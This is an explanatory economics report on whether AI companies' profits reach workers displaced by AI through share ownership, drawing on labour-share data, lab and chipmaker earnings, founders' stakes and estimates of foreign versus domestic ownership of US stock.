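# Who owns the companies that profit from AI, and whether the gains reach displaced workers

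## What would have to be true for AI profits to reach displaced workers through the stock market?

AI profits are what companies earn, after costs, from selling, hosting, supplying or using AI. They can go to chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud companies that rent out computing on a very large scale (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), labs that develop the leading models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and ordinary firms that use those models to cut costs or sell more. Nearly all of these companies belong to shareholders, so the profits do too.

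AI can also do work that people used to do for pay. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job, hours or pay as a result, or who is never hired. The number of displaced workers is still in dispute. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said at Yale in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, though he saw signs of it among younger, less experienced workers (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). If the number grows, it will matter a good deal whether the people who lose pay also own part of the companies that gain.

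The labour share is the part of national income that goes to pay for work. The rest goes to profits, interest, rent and the replacement of worn-out equipment. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell to 52.8% in the next quarter. A broader Commerce Department figure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as Main Street Independent (2026) reported in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*. The Commerce figure is lower partly because gross domestic income includes items such as the rental value of homes, and partly because the Bureau adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

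Most of the decline in the labour share predates AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) dated the record low to before the AI boom, and reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains in US productivity also predate AI. *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised an analysis by the Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala, who attributed about 40% of the 7.5-point fall since the 1990s to the way the government measures the labour share. After a tax reform in 1986, many business owners moved to company forms in which their earnings appear as business profit instead of wages. Computers and software wear out quickly, so more of output goes on replacing them, which lowers the labour share without making any owner richer. The Bureau also counts pay in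 company stock only when the employee gains full title to it or cashes it in, not when the employer grants it.

That leaves about 4.5 points of real change, which Duggirala attributed to higher profit margins at dominant firms, automation and workers' weaker bargaining position. Barr named much the same causes and also found that the downward trend remains after the accounting adjustments, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). So income has moved from workers to owners. AI may move more of it the same way, but the record low doesn't measure AI's effect.

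### The claim

A common reassurance is that workers and owners are largely the same people. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of American families held stock in some form in 2025, down slightly from 58% in 2022, based on the Federal Reserve's three-yearly Survey of Consumer Finances. Only 19% held shares in individual companies. The others owned stock only indirectly, which includes holdings through stock mutual funds, retirement accounts that invest in stock, and other managed assets, according to *Statistics & Data Visualizations* from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Participation is much lower in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, credits the 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement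 account, with opening financial assets to the general public.

In the strongest version of the argument, when a firm replaces some of its staff with AI, the wages it stops paying become profit after the cost of the AI, either at the firm itself or at the companies that sold it the chips, computing and model. An index fund holds every company in a market index, usually in proportion to market value, so a family with money in one owns a small share of all the listed companies involved. That family gains from the higher profits even as it loses wages. If AI also makes the economy more productive, profits rise by more than wages fall, and owners can come out ahead even after bearing the whole loss. No legislature has to act and no agency has to work out who lost income, because the gains reach families through accounts that already exist.

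The ownership channel is the route by which AI profits reach households through shares they hold directly or through funds and pensions. It is a credible idea in economic theory. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) includes it in a formal model in which households may lose labour income but gain through their claims on capital.

People who favour spreading AI's gains through the stock market tend to want wider share ownership than exists now. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, argued in his 2026 letter to investors that ownership must broaden as AI drives the markets, according to Time. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes larger household savings and new financial tools as an answer to job losses from AI.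 The economist Betsey Stevenson argues that people who lose their jobs to AI also lose their wages, and that only deliberate policy will give them a share of the new wealth, according to a summary by the University of Michigan's Ford School.

### What a share gives its holder

A share is a fraction of a company. If a nurse owns ten of a company's 1,000 shares, she owns 1% of the company. If the company earns $10,000 after tax in a year, $100 of that profit belongs to her in an economic sense. She can't demand the money, though, because the company's directors decide what to do with it. They have a few ways of getting it to her.

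They may pay a dividend, a cash payment on every share. If they pay out $4,000, that is $4 a share, and the nurse receives $40.

They may also have the company buy back some of its own shares and cancel them. If the shares trade at $150 and the company spends $3,000, it retires 20 shares and 980 remain. The nurse gets no cash unless she sells, but her ten shares now make up 1.02% of the company, so she has a slightly larger claim on each later year's profit.

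The directors keep the last $3,000 and spend it on servers. If the servers bring in more than they cost, future profits are higher and the nurse could sell her shares for more. If they don't, she loses her part of that $3,000.

Now suppose that investors come to believe the company's profits will double for good, starting next year. In textbook terms the price of a share is the sum of the payments that investors expect from it, each marked down for the wait:

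price = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the payment per share that investors expect next year, D₂ is the payment they expect the year after, and r is the yearly return they require. If every D doubles and r stays the same, the price also doubles, from $150 to $300. The nurse's ten shares rise from $1,500 to $3,000 before the company has earned an extra dollar. Her $1,500 gain is unrealised because she has not sold the shares, and it disappears if investors return to their earlier expectations.

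Much of the discussion of AI and household wealth concerns rising share prices. The value of American households' stock rose by about $10 trillion in 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, but that figure covers the whole market and reflects profits investors hope for. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that stock values can rise immediately in anticipation of growth from AI, and that owners would tend to spend more as a result. People who sell their shares can collect the gain, but they give up the later profits. Adding those profits to the price rise would therefore count the same money twice.

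A jump in a share price reflects many years of expected profit, so comparing it with one year of lost pay overstates how much owning stock compensates the worker. The matching loss is all the pay the worker will miss over the years in which those profits arrive. Comparing one year's profit with one year's pay is simpler.

### The test

For a single household, over a single year, the comparison is:

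**net result = (household's share of all AI-company ownership × AI profits after tax) − pay lost**

or, in symbols, N = s × P − W. If N is above zero, the household has gained more as an owner than it has lost as a worker. It breaks even when s equals W divided by P.

The term s is the fraction of all ownership in companies with AI profits that belongs to the household. Shares held through funds and pension accounts count as belonging to the beneficial owner, the person who receives the gains. This is different from the fraction of the household's savings invested in AI stocks, since a young couple with all their money in Nvidia still own a tiny fraction of Nvidia. If a household owns a larger fraction of some companies than others, s is the average of those fractions, weighted by each company's AI profits.

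P is the total after-tax profit those companies make from AI in a year. For a company such as Microsoft, which sold software long before the current models, P includes only the part of its profit that comes from AI. P also excludes savings that competition forces a firm to pass on in lower prices, because those reach people as customers and can benefit a family that owns no shares. The company pays tax on its profit first, and the shareholder may pay again on dividends and on gains from selling shares, so the right deduction varies somewhat from one household to the next.

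W is the pay the household loses in the same year because AI does the work. It includes wages and benefits, pay lost to shorter hours, and the drop in salary when someone moves to a worse-paid job. It should be net of tax to match P. For a graduate nobody hires, W is the salary they would have earned, which doesn't appear in payroll records.

Bayraktar's model contains the same comparison in a more general form. In it, firms earn what he calls automation rents, Π: the wages they no longer pay for tasks that machines now do, minus the cost of the automation and any tax on it. Domestic households own a fraction θ of these rents, and the rest leaves the country or otherwise escapes them. Among domestic households the rents go out in proportion to wealth. A household with wealth k, in an economy where total wealth is K, therefore receives

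θ × (k/K) × Π

so that s in the simple formula corresponds to θ × k/K. Two things can make it small: foreigners may own much of the companies, or the household may own little of what stays at home. For a household with no wealth k is zero, and the payment is zero however large Π becomes.

In Bayraktar's model, low-skilled households lose paid work as automation spreads. At the level of automation firms choose in his baseline, low-skilled workers keep only about a fifth of their former paid tasks, while high-skilled workers gain some. The wage for each remaining unit of work can also change, so better pay may offset part of a household's loss. In the simple formula, this means a smaller W. He presents the baseline as a stress test, and its severity comes from his choice of inputs.

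Bayraktar's results depend heavily on those inputs. Automation lowers total household consumption when ownership is concentrated, retraining prospects are poor, low-skilled work is heavily exposed and older equipment quickly becomes obsolete. It raises consumption when ownership is broader, productivity is stronger, and exposure and obsolescence are lower. Because several inputs change together, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to ownership. His rough reading of current US data places the economy near the border between the two cases. The model also has no ordinary stock market, because he fixes the price of capital at one. It therefore helps assess whether profits reach households, but leaves out rising share prices.

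To put real figures into N = s × P − W, one has to know:

- how large AI profits are, and at which companies;
- who owns those companies, once the funds and pension accounts are out of the way;
- what taxes take before the money reaches an owner;
- whether the people who lose pay are also people who own shares.

The last item is harder to check because it requires information about the same family's job and savings. Separate statistics on who owns stock and who loses work are not enough.

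### Why an average across households cannot settle it

The sum of N over every household in the country is the profit that domestic households receive minus all the pay they lose. That total may well be positive even if the households that lost pay are worse off. Suppose one of ten families loses $50,000 in pay to AI, while profits rise by $60,000 and go entirely to two of the others. The average family is $1,000 better off, but the family that lost the pay is $50,000 worse off.

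Dynan and colleagues supply a more realistic version in their study of the federal budget. In two of their scenarios, AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, and after three decades the economy is about 16% larger than it would otherwise be. Average income is the same in both, but in one everybody's income rises in proportion, while in the other all the additional income goes to the top fifth. In their most drastic scenario, productivity grows a full percentage point faster, 6% fewer people work, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. Average income is highest in this scenario, but a displaced worker from the other four fifths gets nothing through ownership. Dynan and colleagues assume the distribution instead of deriving it and attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so these are not forecasts. They do show that growth alone does not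 determine who gains.

Averages of actual wealth have the same problem. According to Beren, among families who held individual shares in 2025, the mean holding was $524,300 and the median, or middle, holding was $30,000. A small number of very large portfolios pull up the mean. Between 2022 and 2025, mean net worth rose by 7% after inflation and median net worth by 2%, while the median for the fifth of families with the lowest incomes fell by 6%, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). The mean can also understate how typical families did. Between the same surveys, mean family income fell by 6% while the median rose by 7%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

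Using the median instead of the mean helps only a little, because the family with median wealth may not be one that AI puts out of work. If Barr is right that the first signs of AI replacing workers are among the younger and less experienced, the losses are falling on people who have had the fewest years to pay into a retirement account. People whom no firm hires have no workplace account to pay into.

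## How much of the value AI creates becomes profit, and which companies get it?

Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, $100 for software that reads contracts. Anthropic rents most of the computers that run the model from cloud companies, which fill their data centres with chips that Nvidia and a few rivals design. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it pays TSMC of Taiwan to make its chips and buys memory from firms such as SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea. All of these companies depend on utilities for electricity and on firms that sell cooling equipment, transformers and buildings. Each company keeps what remains after paying its suppliers and staff, and these remainders make up much of the P in the household test.

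### The labs

According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $34.5 billion, more than half of it on computing and infrastructure. The company therefore spent about $104 for every $100 it received from customers.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and it had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Excluding stock pay and the donation charge, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and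 costs jumped in the third quarter*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Both readings are defensible, but a test about owners should count stock pay as a cost. Although it uses no cash, it gives employees a share of the company that the other owners give up.

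OpenAI is much further from a profit than Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion a quarter earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Including stock pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. The two labs' sales are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

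Much of the labs' spending goes to cloud companies. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. The figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified.

### The cloud companies

Amazon's cloud arm, the largest, earned an operating profit of $12.5 billion on revenue of $35.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Google's cloud arm earned $5.3 billion on $17.7 billion. These margins are healthy, but the figures cover every kind of hosting, from airline bookings to video, and neither company reports a separate profit for AI. Any estimate of P also has to exclude the paper gains on stakes in AI labs that some cloud companies include in their total earnings.

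The cloud companies are also spending most of the cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after paying for buildings and equipment, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025 because it spent $50.7 billion more on property and equipment, mainly for AI. It then said it planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Amazon's shareholders own the new data centres, but whether these are worth what they cost depends on payments that customers have mostly not made yet.

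Anthropic is one of those customers. It has committed about $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, Rijo reported. It owes $447.5 billion of that before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to MarketWatch. If its sales stall, its suppliers' expected profits shrink too.

### The chip and memory makers

The largest profits from AI are in chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Of every $100 in sales, about $25 went on producing the goods and $8 on research, sales and administration. That left $67 of operating profit, or $56 after tax and other items. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through buybacks and dividends, about 43% of its net income.

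TSMC made a net profit of NT$763 billion on revenue of NT$1,494 billion ($46.7 billion), according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). Its operating margin was 58.7%, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). TSMC also makes the main chips in Apple's phones, so only part of this profit comes from AI.

Memory has been even more profitable. SK hynix makes high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Its operating profit reached 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion), an 80% margin, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Revenue rose 328% from a year earlier and operating profit rose 632%, as happens when prices rise much faster than costs. SK hynix (2026) reported a far lower net profit of 39.8 trillion won. Samsung estimated its operating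 profit at 107.4 trillion won on revenue of 195 trillion, according to 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, though Samsung also sells phones and televisions.

Margins are more ordinary further down the chain. Vertiv, an American maker of power and cooling equipment for data centres, earned about $0.5 billion on sales of $2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

| Company | Period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit ($bn) | Profit per $100 of sales |
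|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before stock pay | Q3 2026 | 10.0 | −10.9 | −$109 |
| Anthropic | Q3 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | −$3 |
| Amazon's cloud arm | Q4 2025 | 35.6 | 12.5 | $35 |
| Nvidia | Aug–Oct 2026 | 115.8 | 77.5 | $67 |
| TSMC | Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 27.4 | $59 |
| SK hynix | Q3 2026 | 78.8 | 62.8 | $80 |
| Samsung, all products | Q3 2026, estimate | 147 | 81 | $55 |
| Vertiv | Q3 2025 | 2.7 | 0.5 | $19 |

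*The Korean companies' figures are in dollars at the exchange rate that Nam used.*

### Why this year's profits run ahead of customers' payments

Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, and $60.1 billion of that came from the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion over roughly the same months. The comparison is incomplete because other companies also earn money from AI, for instance by selling better-targeted advertising. Even so, much of what the chipmakers earn is money that other companies are investing and hope to recover from customers later.

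Accounting rules widen the gap. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 million of Nvidia equipment and expects it to last five years. Nvidia books the sale at once and, at its current margin, reports $67 million of operating profit. The cloud company spreads the cost over the five years, so its profit falls by only $20 million in the first. The two companies' combined profit therefore rises by $47 million that year, even if no customer buys any computing. By the end of the fifth year, the cloud company has deducted the full $100 million, and the two companies have a combined loss unless customers have paid at least $33 million for the computing.

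A saver whose index fund holds both companies gains from this sale as a part-owner of Nvidia and pays for it as a part-owner of the cloud company. Adding up one year's reported profits along the chain therefore gives a P that is too high if the boom ends badly. It might be too low if the equipment keeps earning money for years after its owner has written it off.

### Companies that use AI to cut costs

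The law firm in the example may gain too, if the software does work for which it used to pay junior lawyers. Such savings correspond most directly to lost pay, but they are the hardest to find. A company's accounts show what it spent on wages and software, but not the wages it would have paid without the software. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in late 2025 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 customer-service staff and had saved it $60 million. It reported a net loss of $95 million in the same quarter, so an outsider could not have detected the saving from its profits alone.

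*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, early 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives did expect gains over the following three. The answers depend on what managers notice, and better models have come out since the survey, so it is weak evidence about late 2026. At the time, though, few firms thought they had much savings to pass on.

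A firm that saves money with AI may not keep the savings for long. If AI software lets one insurer handle claims for $30 less per customer, its profit rises by up to $30 per customer. Once its rivals buy the same software, one of them will cut premiums to win business and the others will have to follow, which passes the saving on to policyholders.

### Do customers get most of the value anyway?

Some economists would object that focusing on owners misses where the benefits of a new technology usually go. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus gave the best-known estimate, that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

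Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of making something. An innovator who could shut out every rival would keep the old price and pocket the whole saving. With rivals about, the price falls and the innovator keeps only part of it, and that part shrinks as others copy the idea and patents expire. Nordhaus derived equations that link these profits to productivity growth, and applied them to American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first and that their advantage faded by about 20% a year. A stripped-down version of the calculation is:

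share kept = α × ρ / (ρ + λ)

Here α is the share of the saving that the innovator keeps at first, λ is the rate at which that share fades, and ρ is the yearly discount rate on future benefits, after allowing for growth. With α at 7%, λ at 20% and ρ at 9%, the answer is 2.2%.

Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate is an average for a whole economy over half a century. It includes many small improvements that nobody could have patented, and its data end before Google and Amazon became dominant. It also counts only economic rent, which is profit above the return investors need in order to put up the money. If a data centre must return 10% a year to attract investors and it returns 12%, only two points are rent. The other ten also go to the owners, but the estimate leaves them out. AI needs far more buildings and machinery than most software does, so owners could collect a great deal of money from it even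 if they earned almost no rent.

Estimates of what users gain from AI suggest that much of its value goes to customers. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported online experiments that offered people money to give up generative AI for a month. American users wanted $98 on average, which comes to roughly $97 billion in 2024 for about 82 million users. The main providers took in about $7 billion from American users that year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the yearly gain at $172 billion by early 2026.

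These figures may be too high, because people tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. They also leave out the benefit to people who never open a chatbot but buy from firms that use one. Both effects are hard to measure. Still, customers were clearly gaining more than the labs when revenue was a small fraction of the value users placed on the products and the labs were losing money.

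### Will competition hold?

Competition among the labs looks strong. Nolan reported that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Lower prices also contributed to OpenAI's growth, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release models that anyone can download and run, which limits what a lab can charge for ordinary work.

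Nvidia's operating margin of 67% is probably mostly rent, even allowing for years of risky research, because the company owns few factories and needs little capital for its size. TSMC has to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on factories, so more of its profit is a normal return. SK hynix is earning rent from a memory shortage. It lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when memory was plentiful, and such rents have usually ended when new factories opened. This one may last longer than most. Nam reported that SK hynix expects the shortage to continue through 2030 and that long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Cloud companies and labs pay these suppliers' rents, so part of the rent is profit moved from their shareholders to the suppliers' shareholders, not additional profit.

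The argument that AI will depart from Nordhaus's pattern rests mainly on what could happen next. Few companies can sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which keeps newcomers out. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is to use its models to build better ones, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If that works for one lab and the others cannot catch up, its advantage might grow at the stage when Nordhaus's innovators would have been losing theirs. In the simple formula, a company that keeps 30% of the saving at first and loses its edge at 10% a year ends up with 14% of the total value, more than six times Nordhaus's estimate. Nobody has good evidence yet for numbers like those, and current prices at the labs suggest the opposite.

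If customers capture nearly all the value AI creates, share ownership should pay out relatively little. Strong market power would raise the payout to shareholders and leave customers with less. Either way, the gains aren't directed at people who lost work. Users in the Collis and Brynjolfsson experiments valued generative AI at a little under $1,200 a year each, and a person who has lost a $50,000 salary gets about the same benefit from a chatbot as a neighbour who still has a job.

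## Who ultimately owns the listed technology companies?

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, and that profit belongs to the owners of its roughly 24.3 billion shares. Companies listed in the United States must name every holder of more than 5% in the proxy statement they send shareholders before each annual meeting. Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists two such holders, the asset managers BlackRock, with 7.43%, and Vanguard Capital Management, with 7.31%. Jensen Huang, the founder who runs the company, has 3.58%. State Street, the third big manager of index funds, holds less than 5%. Its stake was worth $173.3 billion in early 2026, about half as much as BlackRock's, according to HoldingsIntel (2026).

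Read literally, the list gives two financial firms about a seventh of Nvidia. Hardly any of that money is theirs.

### From the registered holder to the beneficial owner

If a teacher puts $10,000 into a BlackRock index fund that is 8% Nvidia, she has $800 in Nvidia, but her name isn't on Nvidia's shareholder register. For most listed American shares, the registered holder is Cede & Co., which acts for the clearing house that settles share trades. The clearing house records how many of those shares each bank and broker holds. The fund's bank records how many belong to the fund, and the fund or her broker records how much of the fund belongs to her. Dividends pass down the same chain.

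BlackRock chooses how to vote the fund's shares and collects a fee. The cheapest American index funds charge about 0.03% a year, or $3 on the teacher's $10,000. If Nvidia's share price doubles, she gains $800 and BlackRock's yearly fee rises by 24 cents.

Nvidia nevertheless calls BlackRock a "beneficial owner", because the SEC's rules apply that term to anyone with the power to vote or sell shares. In the economic sense, which is the one that matters for compensating workers, the beneficial owner is the teacher. Huang's 3.58% stake also includes 58.7 million shares that he beneficially owns only in the SEC's sense. They belong to his family's charitable foundation, and he helps to control them but has no financial interest in them. Without them, his stake is 3.34%.

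The lists also go out of date. BlackRock's 7.43% comes from a filing about its holdings at the end of 2023. Vanguard's whole stake in Nvidia was 9.3% at the end of 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *VANGUARD GROUP INC* (2026). Vanguard reorganised in January 2026 and its subsidiaries began to report separately, so Nvidia now lists only one of them. Vanguard no longer appears on the list at Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), although its last combined filing would have put it at about 8.5% of one class of shares. A reader comparing two years' lists could mistake this change in who files the form for a huge sale.

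To find the beneficial owners of shares held through an asset manager, one has to replace the manager with its funds, the funds with their investors, and any institutional investor, such as a pension plan, with the people it serves. Nobody outside the managers can do this for Nvidia alone, since funds do not publish the names of their clients, but a rough estimate is possible for all American stock taken together. Funds matter a great deal to that estimate because, excluding money market funds, they held $28.0 trillion of shares at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *Non-MMF Investment Funds; Corporate Equities; Asset, Level* (2026).

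### What the founders own

Founders are easy to identify as owners because the company has to name them. At some companies, though, their share of the votes differs greatly from their share of the profits.

| Company | Founder | Share of votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | about 8.9% | about 8.9% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% |
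| Alphabet | Larry Page | 27.4% | at least 3.2% |
| Alphabet | Sergey Brin | 25.3% | at least 3.0% |

*Shares of profits at Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet are calculated from the share counts in the companies' 2026 filings.*

Amazon has one class of shares, so each shareholder's portion of the votes matches their portion of the profits. Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026) reports that Amazon's executives and directors together hold nearly 954 million shares, or 8.9% of the company, and that Jeff Bezos owns all but 3.4 million of them. His stake was worth $255 billion in May 2026, compared with BlackRock's $197 billion, so Amazon's largest shareholder is an individual who keeps the gains himself.

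Meta's Class A and Class B shares have the same claim on profits, but a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg controls 341.8 million Class B shares, which is nearly all of them and 13.5% of the 2,538 million shares in both classes. He can therefore decide every ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of directors, and has the final say on how soon profits are paid out, although other shareholders have a claim on more than 86% of those profits.

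Alphabet also has a third class of shares, which carry no votes but a full claim on profits. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists 5,438 million of these Class C shares, close to half of the company. The proxy statement leaves out the founders' Class C holdings, so the table gives only minimum figures for Page and Brin. Google created the class in 2014 by giving every shareholder one Class C share for each share they already had. If each founder still held one Class C share for every Class B share he has now, he would have a claim on about 6% of the profits.

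Huang's stake in Nvidia, leaving out the foundation, gives him a claim on about $2.2 billion of the company's latest quarterly profit. Employees hold a good deal of stock too. At the end of 2025, Meta's staff were due to receive about 115 million shares if they stayed long enough, equal to 4.5% of the company and worth $76 billion at that day's price. A software engineer at Meta might lose work to AI and still come out ahead, but few other workers have an employer whose shares gain so much from AI.

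Even so, founders receive a small part of the profits at Nvidia and well under a fifth at the other three. Most of the money goes to a very large number of smaller owners.

### How American stock divides among types of owner

The Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts, a quarterly record of who owns and owes what in the American economy, sort stockholders into 18 categories. These are poorly suited to identifying beneficial owners because funds and pension plans are listed as holders in their own right. The "household sector" is whatever remains after the Fed has counted everyone else, so it also includes charities, university endowments and American hedge funds.

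Two researchers at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, re-sorted the figures. Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024), in *Who's Left to Tax?*, first removed the shares that companies own in one another, which would otherwise count twice. They split the household sector into taxable accounts, individual retirement accounts and nonprofits. Then they assigned the $17.0 trillion of stock in funds to the funds' investors, using the Fed's data on who owns mutual funds. The Fed has no such breakdown for exchange-traded funds, whose units trade like shares, so they assumed that the two kinds of fund have the same mix of owners. Finally, they took out shares in foreign companies. These are the results for the end of 2022:

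| Type of owner | All US stock | Publicly traded US stock |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 42% | 32% |
| American retirement accounts and pensions | 27% | 34% |
| Americans' taxable accounts | 27% | 28% |
| Nonprofits, governments and some life insurance accounts | about 4% | about 6% |

The second column applies to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. If their owners resemble the average, about $32 of every $100 they earn belongs to foreigners, $34 to Americans' retirement savings, $28 to Americans who hold shares or funds in taxable accounts, and $6 to everyone else. Individual companies will differ from the average, Meta most obviously, and the figures predate most of the AI boom.

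Americans' taxable accounts held 81% of publicly traded stock in 1965, but they no longer hold most of it. Retirement accounts have since grown from 7% to 34%, and the foreign share rose from 8% in 1986 to 21% in 2007 and 32% in 2022. This shift matters for taxes because the United States taxes foreigners and retirement accounts lightly or not at all. Retirement accounts are now the largest American group, which seems to support the claim that workers are owners, but their total doesn't show how many people share it, and stock is divided very unequally among American households.

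Traditional pensions, which promise a set payment, held about 7% of all US stock in 2022, and about three-quarters of that was in plans for government employees. A retired firefighter in such a plan gets the same pension whether Nvidia rises or falls. The government has to cover any shortfall, so taxpayers could count as the beneficial owners of the plan's stock, as Rosenthal and Mucciolo note.

Based on the two household rows, θ, the domestic fraction in Bayraktar's formula, is 62% for the listed American companies. This estimate is generous because it counts stock held by pension plans as if the plans' members owned it.

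### Why estimates of the foreign share differ

Published estimates of the foreign-owned share of American stock range from under a quarter to more than two-fifths. Most of the gap comes from what they include in the denominator, and readers can follow the arithmetic in Rosenthal and Mucciolo's own numbers.

After removing double counting, total stock holdings were $47.8 trillion, of which foreigners held $11.4 trillion, or 24%. But the total includes $10.3 trillion of Americans' shares in foreign companies, such as Toyota or TSMC. Without those, the foreign share of American stock is 30%. Also excluding American companies that do not trade on an exchange, which foreigners seldom buy small stakes in, raises it to 32%.

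The 42% figure is higher because it includes companies that foreigners own outright or nearly so, such as the American subsidiary of Siemens, the German engineering group. Statisticians count these holdings as direct investment, a category that covers any stake of 10% or more. The profits go abroad, but savers cannot buy this stock on an exchange. It should be counted in a study of who gains from a cut in corporate tax. For the profits of Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon, 32% is the better starting point.

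Raw Federal Reserve figures can put foreign ownership even lower than 24%. The main stock table in the Fed's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) also includes the shares of exchange-traded funds, according to the notes. If one of those funds owns Nvidia stock, the total counts both the Nvidia shares and the fund's shares, which makes the foreign portion look smaller than it is.

The remaining uncertainties are minor by comparison. Many American investors put money into hedge funds legally based in places like the Cayman Islands, and the Fed counts those funds' holdings as foreign. Rosenthal and Mucciolo estimated that correcting for this would shift about 1% of publicly traded stock, and 2% of all stock, from foreign to American ownership. The year measured also matters a little. Rosenthal's earlier study with Theo Burke, published in 2020, put the foreign share of all US stock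 at about 40% in 2019.

Foreign ownership weakens the compensation argument regardless of which Americans own shares. If AI moved $100 from American pay to the profits of listed American companies without raising output, Americans would lose $100 as workers and get back about $68 as owners. Rosenthal and Mucciolo cite a 2023 paper by Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri, which concluded that rising company values had left a representative American household worse off because foreigners own so much of the stock.

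Higher output from AI could make up for the profits that go abroad. Americans also own foreign shares, worth $10.3 trillion at the end of 2022, nearly as much as the $11.4 trillion of American stock that foreigners held outside direct investment. Because Nvidia, the largest cloud companies and the leading labs are American, foreigners who own a slice of the American market receive more AI profit than Americans receive from their foreign shares. The two flows would nearly cancel if AI profits arose evenly across the world's companies.

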